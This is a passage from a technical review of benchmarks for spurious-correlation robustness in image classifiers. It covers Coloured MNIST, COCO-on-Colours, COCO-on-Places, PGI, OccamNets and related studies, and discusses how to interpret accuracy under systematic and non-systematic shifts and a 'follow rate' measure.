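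The advice is sound, but the evidence that different algorithms suit different shifts is weak. VREx and GroupDRO scored +1 in the correlation group only because of Colored MNIST, where VREx reached 56.3% and GroupDRO 32.5%. On CelebA and NICO, both stayed within ERM's error bar. Of the 30 comparisons with ERM on those two datasets, only RSC on NICO showed a gain larger than ERM's error bar, and RSC's own error bar overlaps ERM's. In the diversity group, 19 of 60 comparisons showed such a gain, but the largest was 1.3 percentage points. ERM's error bar on PACS rounds to 0.0, so a gain of 0.1 points was enough for a +1 there.

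IRM, the method proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, had the highest accuracy on Colored MNIST, but its 60.2% was only about 10 points above the 50% expected from guessing between the two classes. ERM's 29.9% shows that it mostly relied on colour, which led it to the wrong answer. On CelebA, IRM was 1.8 points below ERM. Ye and colleagues also chose the settings for Colored MNIST and CelebA using images that resembled the test set, but did not do this for any dataset in the diversity group, so the groups differ in more than the type of shift.

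An experiment with ImageNet-V2, a second test set collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure, gives some support for the distinction. People can hardly see a difference between the two datasets, but the estimated correlation shift is 0.49 and the diversity shift only 0.01. ERM scored 32.4%, ahead of CORAL (31.9%), SagNet (31.0%) and RSC (28.3%), all of which had equalled or beaten it in the diversity group. However, ImageNet-V2 has only ten images per class, which is very few for estimating a density. Random error could inflate the estimated shift, because the formula adds up absolute differences, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel.

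The choice of starting network can matter more than the choice among these algorithms. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) reports an improvement of more than 20% on NICO over the methods Ye and colleagues tested. Its method started from a large model trained on images and text, whereas Ye and colleagues trained their NICO networks from scratch.

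### Changing a feature that never predicted the label

Real test images often differ from training images in several ways at once. For example, the background may have appeared with another class in training, and the lighting may also be new. To study such combinations, Xu and Jaakkola (2021), in *Learning Representations That Support Robust Transfer of Predictors*, built images from three kinds of feature. The *invariant* feature determines the label, as object features do, and the *non-causal* feature is a confound. The *dummy* feature varies from image to image but is unrelated to the label in training.

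In the first dataset, 10C-CMNIST, the three features are the shape of the digit, its colour and the colour behind it. The dataset has 60,000 images in ten classes. The second, SceneCOCO, has 10,000 small images of ten kinds of object, such as boats and zebras, pasted onto scenes such as beaches and canyons. In SceneCOCO, the scene is the confound and the object's colour is the dummy feature.

Each dataset has two training environments with different confound strengths. In 10C-CMNIST, every digit in the first environment has its class's colour, and between 85% and 95% do in the second. (The remainder get a random colour, which is sometimes their own.) In the test set, all the digits get random colours, so this is random reassignment, not systematic shift. Xu and Jaakkola then compared three situations:

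- Only the dummy feature changes. ERM scored 98.0% on 10C-CMNIST, almost the same as the 98.3% of a network trained on images like those in the test. On SceneCOCO the figures were 64.3% and 66.9%.
- Only the link between confound and label changes, with the dummy feature held constant, for example with a black background behind every digit. Xu and Jaakkola call this *label-correlated shift*, and it did much more damage. In one comparison on 10C-CMNIST with biased digit colours, ERM scored 57%.
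- Both change. All the methods did worse than under label-correlated shift alone.

The first result shows why a diversity score is a poor guide to difficulty. Xu and Jaakkola picked the background colours separately for each environment, so the test colours could be entirely new. If they were, the diversity shift would be close to 1, as it is for the nine digits under non-systematic shift. ERM still lost only 0.3 points. On one of Ahmed and colleagues' benchmarks, where the new colours replaced ones that had predicted the label, ERM got only about 27% right. The images differ in other ways too, but the most likely explanation is that a network doesn't learn to rely on a colour that doesn't help predict the label in training. Ye and colleagues warn that the size of their scores does not indicate how difficult a dataset is.

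The third result is harder to explain. One possibility is that an unfamiliar background makes the shape slightly harder to recognise. This would have little effect when shape is the only evidence, but when a familiar colour suggests another digit, a small loss of confidence in the shape may be enough to change the answer.

### A larger study of combined shifts

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* tested combinations on a much larger scale, with 26 methods, eight datasets and more than 100,000 trained models. Five of the datasets come with labels for several attributes. In dSprites, for example, which consists of simple computer-drawn shapes, the task is to name the shape, and the experimenters can vary its colour, its size and the background colour. They built three kinds of training set:

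- With a *spurious correlation*, an attribute goes with the label in 99% of the training images.
- With *low data drift*, some values of an attribute are rare in training.
- With *unseen data shift*, some values are missing from training.

They applied these one, two or three at a time, each to a different attribute, which gave 33 pairs of training and test sets per dataset, or 165 across the five datasets. In the test sets, every combination of attributes was equally common. Three more pairs came from real collections of camera-trap photographs, satellite images and tissue slides.

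Combined shifts were harder than single ones on average. The exception was spurious correlation, which did more damage alone than the other two shifts did together, and adding either of them to it barely lowered accuracy further. This comparison relies mainly on dSprites and CelebA, because the other datasets had too few images for training sets of equal size. Shapes3D, for example, provided 65 training images for spurious correlation but 624 for low data drift.

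This seems to conflict with Xu and Jaakkola, who found that a second change lowered accuracy further. Part of the reason may be that accuracy was already close to the lowest level expected here. When 99% of training images follow the correlation, a network may rely almost completely on the confound, which on these tests gives an accuracy of about 33% for the three shapes of dSprites and 50% for the two classes of CelebA. Xu and Jaakkola's networks were still well above the 10% that relying on digit colour alone would give. The unseen data shift was also mild, since most test images still had familiar values.

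The study also disagrees with Ye and colleagues in finding that a method that helps with one shift tends to help with the others. Both studies tested three of the same algorithms, GroupDRO, IRM and SagNet, and neither found that they made much difference. In this study they averaged 63.3%, 59.8% and 61.1% on the five controlled datasets, compared with 62.4% for ordinary training of the same network. The larger gains came from methods that Ye and colleagues did not test, above all data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly altered copies of its images. The best version, RandAugment, raised the average to 71.5%. Some of its alterations change an image's colours, which would directly weaken a colour confound.

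The study concludes that augmentation works best overall on both synthetic and real images, but its results on the three real datasets are mixed. With networks trained from scratch, the four augmentation methods averaged 51.2%, below the 53.9% of ordinary training. With networks pretrained on ImageNet, they averaged 68.3%, compared with 61.6% for ordinary training.

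## The three original test beds and their results

Few of the datasets in these large comparisons separate the two shifts. Ahmed and colleagues wanted test sets with one known change each, so they built Coloured MNIST, COCO-on-Colours and COCO-on-Places, listed here in order of increasing realism. Each dataset has nine training classes and a tenth that appears only in the held-out class test. In all three, 80% of each class's training images belong to the majority group and 20% to the minority group.

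### Coloured MNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Ahmed and colleagues turned it into a biased dataset as follows:

1. They held out the zeros and kept the digits 1 to 9 as the training classes.
2. They made every pixel either fully on or fully off, because intermediate greys could have produced colours that looked alike by accident.
3. They gave each digit a biasing colour: dark green for 1, dusty pink for 2, red for 3, gold for 4, bright green for 5, royal blue for 6, turquoise for 7, pure blue for 8 and deep pink for 9.
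4. They used that colour for the majority group and ten other colours, all at least 50 units from every biasing colour, for the minority group.
5. They coloured the test digits separately for each test, with ten new colours for the non-systematic one.

Unlike this dataset, the older Colored MNIST shows some training digits in the other class's colour, and ERM copes better with such exceptions. Many of its digits were deliberately mislabelled so that colour would predict the label better than shape and ERM would still fail. Ahmed and colleagues argue that a benchmark should expose the problem without mislabelling the data.

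### Photographed objects on colours and scenes

The other two datasets use objects from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of photographs with an outline of each object. The training classes are boats, aeroplanes, trucks, dogs, zebras, horses, birds, trains and buses, and the held-out class is motorcycles. If a photograph showed several objects of the same kind, Ahmed and colleagues took the largest, and they kept only objects that covered at least 10,000 pixels. They then placed each object on a new background and shrank the picture to 64×64 pixels.

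Each class has 800 training images, 640 from the majority group and 160 from the minority group. Each class also has 100 validation images, used to choose a training method's settings, and 100 images for each test. The training set has 7,200 images in total, far fewer than Coloured MNIST has.

In COCO-on-Colours, the background is a single flat colour, and the nine biasing colours are the same as for the digits. The colour now surrounds the object instead of covering it. In COCO-on-Places, the background is a photograph from Places, a collection sorted by type of scene. Ahmed and colleagues picked scenes with an obvious and distinctive colour or texture:

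| Role | Scenes |
|---|---|
| Biasing backgrounds | beach (boat), canyon (aeroplane), building facade (truck), staircase (dog), sandy desert (zebra), crevasse (horse), bamboo forest (bird), broadleaf forest (train), ball pit (bus) |
| Minority group, all classes | kasbah, lighthouse, pagoda, rock arch |
| New backgrounds for validation | oast house, orchard, viaduct |
| New backgrounds for the non-systematic test | water tower, waterfall, zen garden |

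(A kasbah is a North African fortress, and an oast house is a building for drying hops.)

The non-systematic score therefore depends on just three types of scene. Three other types might have given a noticeably different score, especially if their resemblance to the biasing backgrounds was stronger or weaker. The systematic score depends on one fixed assignment of scenes to classes. For SceneCOCO, Xu and Jaakkola used the same ten objects and 19 scenes but drew ten biasing scenes at random for each run, so the average depends less on any one assignment. They also treated motorcycles as an ordinary class.

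In the code repository *predictive group invariance*, Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021) provide the programs that generate all three datasets, along with sample versions and the groups they inferred for Coloured MNIST.

### Inferring the majority and minority groups

Most of the methods that Ahmed and colleagues wanted to compare require labels showing which training images belong to the majority group. In practice, datasets may lack these labels, so the researchers inferred the groups with a method adapted from Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel.

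They trained an ordinary ERM classifier for one epoch and then paused. For each class, they trained a small network to divide the images into two groups, using the classifier's features as input and maximising a penalty borrowed from IRM. The penalty measures how sensitive each group's average loss is to scaling all the classifier's outputs slightly up or down.

Suppose the classifier relies on colour. More confidence would lower the loss on red 3s, which it usually gets right, while less confidence would lower the loss on 3s in other colours, which it often gets wrong. These effects partly cancel in a group that contains both, so the penalty is largest when the split separates the red 3s from the rest. The method depends on the classifier learning the confound first, which is why the pause comes early in training.

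The inferred groups were correct for 97.3% of images on Coloured MNIST, 98.2% on COCO-on-Colours and 80.4% on COCO-on-Places. If the last figure is the share of images in the right group, it is barely higher than the 80% that would come from putting every image in the majority group. About 1,400 of the 7,200 images would then have been in the wrong group, nearly as many as the whole minority group contains. The groups still carried some information, since several methods improved on ERM when they used them, and random groups worked much worse in preliminary experiments.

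Ahmed and colleagues also used a few true group labels. They designed the small networks using 20 labelled validation images per class from Coloured MNIST, and tuned one setting for each dataset on similar samples.

### Predictive group invariance

PGI, the method Ahmed and colleagues propose, is based on the idea that a classifier should treat both groups of a class alike. A network that identifies 3s by their redness will make confident predictions for the red ones and uncertain predictions for the others, while one that uses shape can make similar predictions for both groups.

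The method splits the classifier into two parts. The first and much larger part turns the picture into a list of features. The last layer turns the features into a probability for each class. For the images of class *c*, let P_c be the average of these probabilities over the majority group and Q_c the average over the minority group. PGI adds a penalty to the usual loss:

total loss = ERM loss + λ × Σ_c KL(Q_c ‖ P_c)

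KL(Q_c ‖ P_c) = Σ_k Q_c(k) × log(Q_c(k) / P_c(k))

The second sum runs over every class *k* the network could predict. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to ordinary errors.

With invented numbers, suppose the network gives red 3s an average probability of 0.98 for "3" and spreads the remaining 0.02 evenly over the other eight digits. For 3s in other colours, the average is only 0.60, with 0.05 for each of the other digits. The divergence is then about 0.90. If the average for the other colours rises to 0.90, with 0.0125 for each wrong digit, the divergence falls to about 0.08.

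The order of Q and P matters because the divergence is not symmetric. In this order, the penalty is large when the minority group's predictions give weight to classes that the majority group's predictions almost rule out. Ahmed and colleagues chose this order because the majority average tends to be correct and confident early in training, so it makes a good target for the minority average.

Training proceeds in three steps:

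1. Train with ERM for one epoch.
2. Infer the two groups in each class, and keep them fixed from then on.
3. Continue training with the penalty, raising its weight gradually from zero to λ.

In the third step, the penalty changes only the part of the network that computes the features, while the ordinary loss also changes the last layer. To lower the penalty, training therefore has to change the features so that they lead to the same answer in both groups. According to Ahmed and colleagues, this puts more emphasis on the features of the minority images and makes colour less important.

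PGI only requires the averages to match, so the network can still be confident about some minority images and wrong about others. The averages could also match because the network had become less sure about the majority group. The ordinary loss discourages this, but a large λ can outweigh it, which may partly explain why PGI loses accuracy on in-distribution tests.

### The other methods

Ahmed and colleagues compared PGI with ERM and with several existing methods, all of which used the same inferred groups:

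- *IRM* penalises the network if scaling its outputs up or down would lower the loss within a group. This is the quantity that the group-finding network tried to maximise.
- *VREx* and *GroupDRO* act on the average losses of the two groups, as they did with environments in Ye and colleagues' comparison.
- *Reweighting* multiplies the loss of every majority image by the same fraction, 1/(λ + 1), so that the minority images have more influence.
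- *Conditional MMD* (maximum mean discrepancy) compares the features of the two groups within each class and penalises any difference in how they are distributed. PGI, by contrast, compares only the average predictions.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried versions of IRM, VREx and GroupDRO that work on each class separately. They used a small four-layer network for the digits and a version of Wide ResNet, a much deeper network, for the two COCO datasets. They trained both from scratch. They chose each method's settings on validation images that included both new and swapped confounds, which is more help than a developer would normally have.

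### What they found

Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers on the in-distribution test, then under non-systematic shift, then under systematic shift. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | Coloured MNIST | COCO-on-Colours | COCO-on-Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 99.6 / 53.3 / 38.7 | 90.6 / 26.8 / 1.1 | 81.1 / 45.3 / 29.2 |
| Reweighting | 98.5 / 75.0 / 84.9 | 42.4 / 47.6 / 49.1 | 81.1 / 45.8 / 30.4 |
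| GroupDRO | 89.5 / 70.5 / 79.2 | 43.1 / 41.3 / 43.2 | 76.1 / 43.7 / 31.8 |
| Conditional MMD | 99.4 / 97.2 / 97.9 | 89.9 / 55.0 / 27.4 | 79.6 / 49.4 / 35.9 |
| PGI | 99.1 / 98.6 / 98.5 | 78.2 / 55.6 / 51.6 | 75.0 / 46.1 / 36.3 |
| Conditional MMD, true groups | – | – | 75.1 / 47.9 / 37.4 |
| PGI, true groups | – | – | 70.6 / 48.1 / 42.7 |

These scores date from 2021 and come from networks trained only on the benchmark's own training images. They no longer show what image classifiers can do, but they remain the reference point for these datasets.

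On Coloured MNIST, PGI almost removed the effect of colour and lost only about half a percentage point on the in-distribution test. Conditional MMD did almost as well. IRM and VREx reached 55.2% and 71.2% under systematic shift, well above ERM but far below PGI and Conditional MMD.

COCO-on-Colours was the hardest dataset for ERM. Ahmed and colleagues call it their most extreme dataset because the confound is so simple compared with the objects. IRM and VREx barely helped, reaching 2.1% and 2.7% accuracy under systematic shift. Reweighting and GroupDRO did much better, but their in-distribution accuracy fell by more than half, probably because the network learned mainly from the 1,440 minority images, which are too few for it to learn nine kinds of object.

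PGI had the best scores under both shifts on COCO-on-Colours, but it lost 12 points on the in-distribution test. That trade-off is worthwhile only if swapped backgrounds are common enough in use. If all other pictures follow the training pattern, PGI makes fewer mistakes than ERM when more than about 20% of pictures have swapped backgrounds. Conditional MMD beats ERM above about 3%, and PGI beats conditional MMD above about 32%. Ahmed and colleagues discuss the trade-off and expect classifiers to meet unusual pictures much less often than the kind they trained on.

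The case for PGI is weaker on COCO-on-Places. With inferred groups, it beat conditional MMD by 0.4 points under systematic shift, which is within the variation between runs, and scored lower on the other two tests. By the same calculation, PGI would beat ERM only if more than about 46% of pictures had swapped backgrounds, compared with about 18% for conditional MMD.

Poorly inferred groups were part of the problem. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the true groups, accuracy under systematic shift rose by 6.4 points for PGI and 1.5 for conditional MMD, but in-distribution accuracy fell further for both. Even with perfect information about which images were exceptions, PGI classified fewer than half of the swapped images correctly.

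### OccamNets

A year later, *OccamNets* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2022) proposed changing the network instead of the training penalty. An ordinary image network sends every picture through all its layers and then averages over the whole image, so the background always contributes. An OccamNet can stop early on easy pictures, and its training encourages it to base each answer on a small part of the image.

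Shrestha and colleagues built one from ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, by adding four *exits* at different depths. Each exit divides the picture into a grid and scores every class in every cell. During training, if the correct class scores lower in a cell than its average across the picture, a penalty pushes that cell towards giving all classes equal scores. The answer then depends mostly on the remaining cells.

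The first exit is designed to learn the confound, so its training gives extra weight to images it already classifies well. The network does not use this exit's predictions afterwards. Training for each later exit gives more weight to images that the previous exit classified poorly. Each later exit has a gate that estimates whether its prediction is correct, and if the estimate is at least 0.5, the network stops at that exit.

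Shrestha and colleagues tested this design on COCO-on-Places and reran PGI, GroupDRO and reweighting on the ordinary ResNet-18. All three used the true groups. These are also historical scores:

| Network and method | In-distribution | Non-systematic | Systematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ERM | 84.9 | 53.2 | 35.6 |
| ResNet-18, reweighting | 84.9 | 52.3 | 35.2 |
| ResNet-18, GroupDRO | 81.6 | 49.3 | 35.3 |
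| ResNet-18, PGI | 77.5 | 52.8 | 42.7 |
| OccamNet version of ResNet-18 | 84.0 | 55.8 | 43.4 |
| OccamNet version with PGI | 82.8 | 55.3 | 43.6 |

(They describe the backgrounds in the last column as "seen, but unbiased". The name is slightly misleading, because under systematic shift each background is biased towards another class.)

PGI scored 42.7% under systematic shift in both studies, but its gain over ERM fell from 13.5 points to 7.1. The second study used ResNet-18, and ERM scored 6.4 points higher with it than with the original network. In that study, PGI also no longer helped with new backgrounds, and it lowered the in-distribution score by 7.4 points.

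Even with the true groups, GroupDRO and reweighting did no better than ERM in the rerun. Badly inferred groups therefore cannot be the only reason both methods originally did little for systematic shift on COCO-on-Places.

The OccamNet matched PGI under systematic shift without using group labels for training, and it lost less than one point on the in-distribution test. Adding PGI to it made almost no difference. However, Shrestha and colleagues chose the OccamNet's settings using validation images with swapped backgrounds, so it had some help from knowledge of the confound. Two other types of network, EfficientNet-B2 and MobileNet-v3, gained about five points under systematic shift from the same changes.

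Most of the benefit came from combining several exits with the restriction to small regions. With a single exit at the end, the score under systematic shift was 35.0%, about the same as ERM's. Without the penalty on grid cells, it was 37.1%.

The restriction should help most when the confound and the object are in different parts of the picture. Shrestha and colleagues' results on another dataset, Biased MNIST, fit this. Each picture contains a digit and some letters, and the digit's colour and the letters are usually the ones associated with that digit's class. An ordinary ResNet-18 was 11 points more accurate when the letters were the usual ones for the digit, and the OccamNet removed this gap. The gap for the digit's colour fell only from 46 points to 35.

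Stopping early did not always work as intended. In one run on COCO-on-Places, 39% of the images with swapped backgrounds left at the first usable exit, and the network classified 27.5% of those correctly. With the usual backgrounds, 55% left there, and 94.7% of those were classified correctly. With new backgrounds, 13% left there. A familiar background apparently made the gate confident even when that background was associated with a different class.

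### Later work

Stone, Ravikumar and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Visual Bias Mitigation by Posterior Estimate Sharpening*, tested a Bayesian version of ResNet-18 on COCO-on-Places. This network keeps several sets of weights and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions disagree. Their method retrains the final layers to reduce the disagreement, counting the most uncertain images more heavily, on the theory that images without the usual confound produce more disagreement. It scored 85.6% on the in-distribution test, 51.2% with new backgrounds and 34.9% with swapped ones.

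The retrained Bayesian network did better than it had before retraining, but slightly worse under both shifts than the ordinary ERM network of Shrestha and colleagues. Stone and colleagues attributed the shortfall to a weak starting point, since the Bayesian network had scored only 33.0% on swapped backgrounds before retraining.

Recent work still pastes COCO objects onto new backgrounds, though not always with the original datasets. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, made new 224×224-pixel images from eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background. Li used 20 existing ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest way to give each kind of object its own background, then tested that pairing on other classifiers and new photographs. The other classifiers averaged 43.7% accuracy, compared with 50.3% for random pairings. Aeroplanes on buildings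 and trucks on the sea accounted for most of the difference, so the choice of pairing can matter even when the objects and backgrounds stay the same.

This is not systematic shift in the strict sense, because the classifiers had learned from ordinary photographs and no one had assigned each class a biasing background. Their training also left them unfamiliar with pasted pictures. To check whether pasting itself affected the results, Li pasted objects back onto their own surroundings. On the new photographs, this alone changed accuracy by more than one percentage point for six of the 20 classifiers, and Li left those six out of the average. COCO-on-Places largely avoids this problem because its training pictures are pasted together in the same way as its test pictures.

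## What each score says about the model

When COCO-on-Colours swaps the backgrounds, the accuracy of an ordinary ERM classifier falls from 90.6% to 1.1%. The usual explanation is that the classifier relied on background colour. That explanation rests on three premises about the test images:

1. The objects are as easy to recognise as in the in-distribution test.
2. The backgrounds are familiar, because each one appeared in hundreds of training images.
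3. The two tests differ only in which object goes with which background.

If all three premises hold, the new pairings must have caused the drop. Pairings make no difference to a classifier that ignores the background, so the size of the drop indicates how much this classifier relies on the background. The benchmark's construction guarantees the second premise, but the other two are open to objections.

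### Can the classifier see the object?

Swapping backgrounds could lower accuracy by making objects harder to see, even if the classifier didn't use the background to identify them. A green train, for example, is harder to see in a forest than in a ball pit. Both tests use the nine biasing backgrounds about equally often, so a background that is difficult for every object cannot explain the drop, but particular combinations of object and background could still contribute to it.

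The best control keeps the test and changes the training. Ahmed and colleagues trained a second ERM network on coloured digits, but gave the minority group the biasing colours of other digits instead of ten extra colours. This network got 97.6% right under systematic shift, compared with 38.7% for the original, so the digits must be legible in their swapped colours. (The second network had met such pairings in training. Its score shows that the test is solvable, not that the network would cope with a surprise.)

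Ahmed and colleagues report this control only for the digits. On COCO-on-Colours, PGI's result is a partial substitute. PGI was trained on the same images as ERM and classified 51.6% of the swapped images correctly, so at least half of those images are recognisable, and poor visibility can explain at most about half of ERM's errors.

Visibility is a more serious problem for benchmarks that test ready-made classifiers. Li compared each combination of object and background with the same objects on plain grey. Accuracy on aeroplanes fell by 51 percentage points on buildings but only 4 on clouds, while accuracy on dogs fell by at most about 2 points on any background. The drop on buildings probably isn't due to an unfamiliar pairing, since 37% of COCO's aeroplane photographs show a building. The clutter of a facade may hide the aeroplane's outline, or the building may lead the classifier to predict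 a bus, but we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

### Pasted edges and matched controls

Cut-out objects have artificial edges, which might confuse a classifier. The COCO benchmarks largely avoid this problem because their training images have the same edges, but the edges could still stand out more on some backgrounds than on others.

Two newer studies suggest that the outlines of pasted objects matter little. When Li blurred them, accuracy on the hardest pairing dropped by 6.2 points instead of 6.5. Trimming a pixel from the outlines also barely changed the drop. Bersch and colleagues measured how abruptly the picture changed at the object's boundary in 30,000 composites. After they adjusted for this and for the object's size and position, accuracy still declined with mismatch for all 35 models.

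A more general solution is to compare each misleading edit with a harmless edit of the same kind. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) defines reliance on a cue this way:

reliance = error rate after a misleading edit − error rate after a matched control edit

In one of its tests, the misleading edit pastes the name of an absent object onto the picture, and the control pastes the name of the object shown. Both pictures contain a pasted word, so the subtraction removes the effect of pasting. *HullProbe* (2026), a study of ship classifiers, likewise swaps in parts from ships of another class and compares the result with swapping in parts from the same class. *Inference Dynamics* uses a "sham edit", which runs the picture through the same editing program but preserves the cue.

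For Ahmed and colleagues' benchmarks, the matched control would be a test in which every object has its own biasing background. The in-distribution test comes close, but a fifth of its images have minority backgrounds. ERM scores 90.6% on this test for COCO-on-Colours, so its accuracy on the images with biasing colours must be between 88% and 100%. A matched comparison would therefore give a drop of between 87 and 99 points, compared with the 89-point drop in the reported scores.

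### Similar biasing colours

Some swaps change the colour only slightly. The biasing colours of the 6s and the 8s, for example, are both blue. A network that treats all blues alike may associate them with both digits, so a 6 in the blue of the 8s would not mislead it much. Such a swap could make the network seem less reliant on colour than it is.

With nine classes and eight wrong colours for each, there are 72 possible swaps, and this pair of blues accounts for two of them. If the swaps are equally common, even perfect accuracy on those two would add only 2.8 points to the score. COCO-on-Places is harder to check, because bamboo forest and broadleaf forest are both biasing backgrounds, and canyons, crevasses and deserts may also look alike. Reporting accuracy separately for each pairing would show whether a few easy swaps are raising the average.

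### Losing a conflict is not the same as ignoring the object

Even when all three premises hold, a network that has learned about shape can still show a large drop. ERM got 99.6% of the coloured digits right on the in-distribution test. If 80% of those digits had their biasing colour, ERM needed at least 98% accuracy on the rest, even if it made no errors on the 80%. Colour couldn't help it with the rest, because every class shares the minority colours. The network could evidently recognise digits by shape, yet it got only 38.7% right when they had a colour associated with a different digit.

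Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, distinguish *cue preference*, which is which cue a model follows when two disagree, from *feature reliance*, which is how much ordinary recognition depends on each. They draw this distinction in a related debate about images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Systematic shift also sets two cues against each other, so it measures cue preference, specifically how often the confound overrides the object.

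Conflict test results also depend on how prominent the experimenter makes each cue. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) found that every model it tested appeared to rely more on shape when the background texture was less prominent. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the "texture" in such images often includes colour and pieces of outline. Coloured digits largely avoid this mixing of cues, because changing the colour of the strokes doesn't change their shape.

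The alternative is to weaken one cue and measure how much accuracy falls. A large fall may mean that the classifier relied heavily on the cue, or that the edit destroyed a lot of useful information. Jiang and colleagues compared blurring, which removes texture, with warping, which distorts shape. They matched the two by how much each reduced the separation between classes in a fixed set of simple image measurements. With the two matched this way, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. Unmatched comparisons had suggested that shape mattered more.

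### Why new colours lower accuracy

A drop under non-systematic shift has two possible causes. The network may have lost a cue, because a new colour gives no hint about the class. Or the unfamiliar colour may disrupt how the network processes the picture, including the shape. The network would then do worse than it would with a familiar colour that gives no hint.

The minority group makes it possible to estimate how much each cause contributes, because its colours are familiar but uninformative:

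| ERM accuracy | Coloured MNIST | COCO-on-Colours |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution test | 99.6% | 90.6% |
| Minority colours (lowest possible value) | 98% | 53% |
| New colours | 53.3% | 26.8% |

The middle row follows from the in-distribution score, as explained above. On the digits, losing the cue lowers the score by less than 2 points, and the new colours account for the remaining 45 or so points of the drop. On COCO-on-Colours, losing the cue accounts for at most 38 points of the 64-point drop.

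ERM seems to have learned a rule like "classify by colour, except for these ten colours, where you classify by shape". A new colour fits neither part of that rule unless it resembles a biasing colour.

Xu and Jaakkola's networks lost almost no accuracy on unfamiliar colours when colour had never predicted the label, so the larger drop here may itself be partly a sign of reliance on the confound.

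A low score with new colours is not enough to show that a network depends on the confound. The second ERM network, trained with swapped colours in its minority group, scored 98.7% on the in-distribution test and 97.6% under systematic shift, so it hardly followed colour. It still fell to 85.1% with new colours. It had seen only nine colours in training, compared with 19 for the original network, which may have left it less prepared for others.

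### Reading the scores in pairs

Neither shift gives the network a helpful colour, so to a first approximation,

accuracy with new colours − accuracy with swapped colours = harm from misleading colours − harm from unfamiliar ones

The results for conditional MMD and PGI on COCO-on-Colours show why both scores are necessary. With new colours, the two methods score almost the same, at 55.0% and 55.6%. With swapped colours, conditional MMD falls to 27.4%, while PGI falls only to 51.6%. Testing with new colours alone would have made the methods look equally robust, even though familiar colours mislead conditional MMD far more easily.

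PGI scored 78.2% on the in-distribution test and lost more than 20 points under either shift. Its small gap of 4 points therefore doesn't show that it ignores colour, since misleading and unfamiliar colours may harm it about equally.

The difference can also be negative. On Coloured MNIST, GroupDRO scored 79.2% with swapped colours but 70.5% with new ones, and reweighting also scored higher with swapped colours. Systematic shift is therefore harder for networks that follow the confound, but not for every network.

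ERM scored 1.1% on the swapped images of COCO-on-Colours, which is far below chance. With 900 test images and nine classes, random guessing would get about 100 right, while ERM got about ten. Its predictions must therefore depend on something that reliably indicates a wrong class, as the background colour does in this test. Ahmed and colleagues do not report which wrong classes ERM predicted, but it is hard to think of an explanation other than background colour.

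GroupDRO has the opposite profile on the same benchmark. Its accuracy is low but stable, at 43.1% on the in-distribution test, 41.3% with new colours and 43.2% with swapped ones, and these differences are within the variation between runs. ERM is more accurate than this even on minority colours, where it has to use the object. A drop in accuracy is therefore only meaningful alongside the accuracy it starts from, since a program that answered "dog" for every picture would show no drop at all while scoring 11.1% in every condition.

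### The follow rate

Accuracy counts wrong answers without distinguishing between them. If a network calls a 3 in the colour of the 7s a 7, it has probably followed the colour, but if it answers 8, it may have misread the shape. The *follow rate* counts the first kind of answer:

F = E[1{ŷ(x) = y_bg}]

Here y_bg is the class that the image's background belonged to in training. The other notation is the same as in the accuracy formula.

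If no object keeps its own background, a classifier that uses only the background has a follow rate of 100%, and one that makes no mistakes has a follow rate of 0%. A classifier that ignores the background but makes mistakes will sometimes name the background's class by chance. With accuracy *a*, *K* classes and backgrounds assigned at random, this should happen on about (1 − a)/(K − 1) of the images. For GroupDRO, which has 43.2% accuracy on COCO-on-Colours, that is about 7%. A much higher follow rate would mean that it relies partly on colour despite its flat scores. Ahmed and colleagues did not report follow rates, but someone could calculate them using their public code and sample datasets.

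Hidayat's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2026), measured the follow rate directly. Hidayat placed MNIST digits as black silhouettes on photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures. Each of the ten digits had its own set of *N* photographs, shared with no other digit. The background was therefore always enough to identify the digit in training, and there was no minority group.

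Hidayat varied *N* from 1 to 64. The background predicts the label perfectly at every *N*, but a network has to memorise more photographs as *N* grows. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, predictivity stays the same while availability falls. One of the two main tests shuffled the training photographs between digits, and the other used unseen photographs.

A single small network had a follow rate close to 100% at the lowest values of *N*. With the photographs shuffled, it got 37.5% of digits right at *N* = 4, 71.3% at *N* = 8 and more than 91% from *N* = 32 upwards, apparently because memorising photographs had become harder than learning the digits. A network trained on digits without backgrounds scored about 94%, so the digit shapes were clear enough to learn. That control can't rule out black digits disappearing against dark photographs, but the high scores at large *N* suggest that this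 was uncommon.

The results also depended on the network and how Hidayat trained it, so the same training images can lead to very different degrees of reliance on the background. At N = 8, two larger networks scored only 13.0% and 26.6% on the shuffled photographs, perhaps because they could memorise more backgrounds. Replacing the small network's loss function, mean squared error, with the more common cross-entropy lowered its score by 33 points.

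Hidayat mainly asked whether an *ensemble* would help. An ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting points. At N = 8, going from one network to eight raised accuracy on shuffled photographs from 71.3% to 88.4% and lowered the follow rate from 26.9% to 16.3%.

At N = 4, averaging eight networks instead of using one raised accuracy from 45.7% to 67.6% on unseen photographs, but only from 37.5% to 42.1% on shuffled ones. This is probably because the networks had all learned the same link between photograph and digit, so a shuffled photograph led them to the same wrong answer. Their mistakes on unseen photographs would differ more, so averaging could cancel some of them.

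### A total above 100%

The ensemble's accuracy and follow rate at N = 8 add up to 104.7%, so at least 4.7% of its answers must have counted towards both. An answer can be both correct and the background's class only if the digit kept its own background, so at least 4.7% of the digits had kept their own backgrounds.

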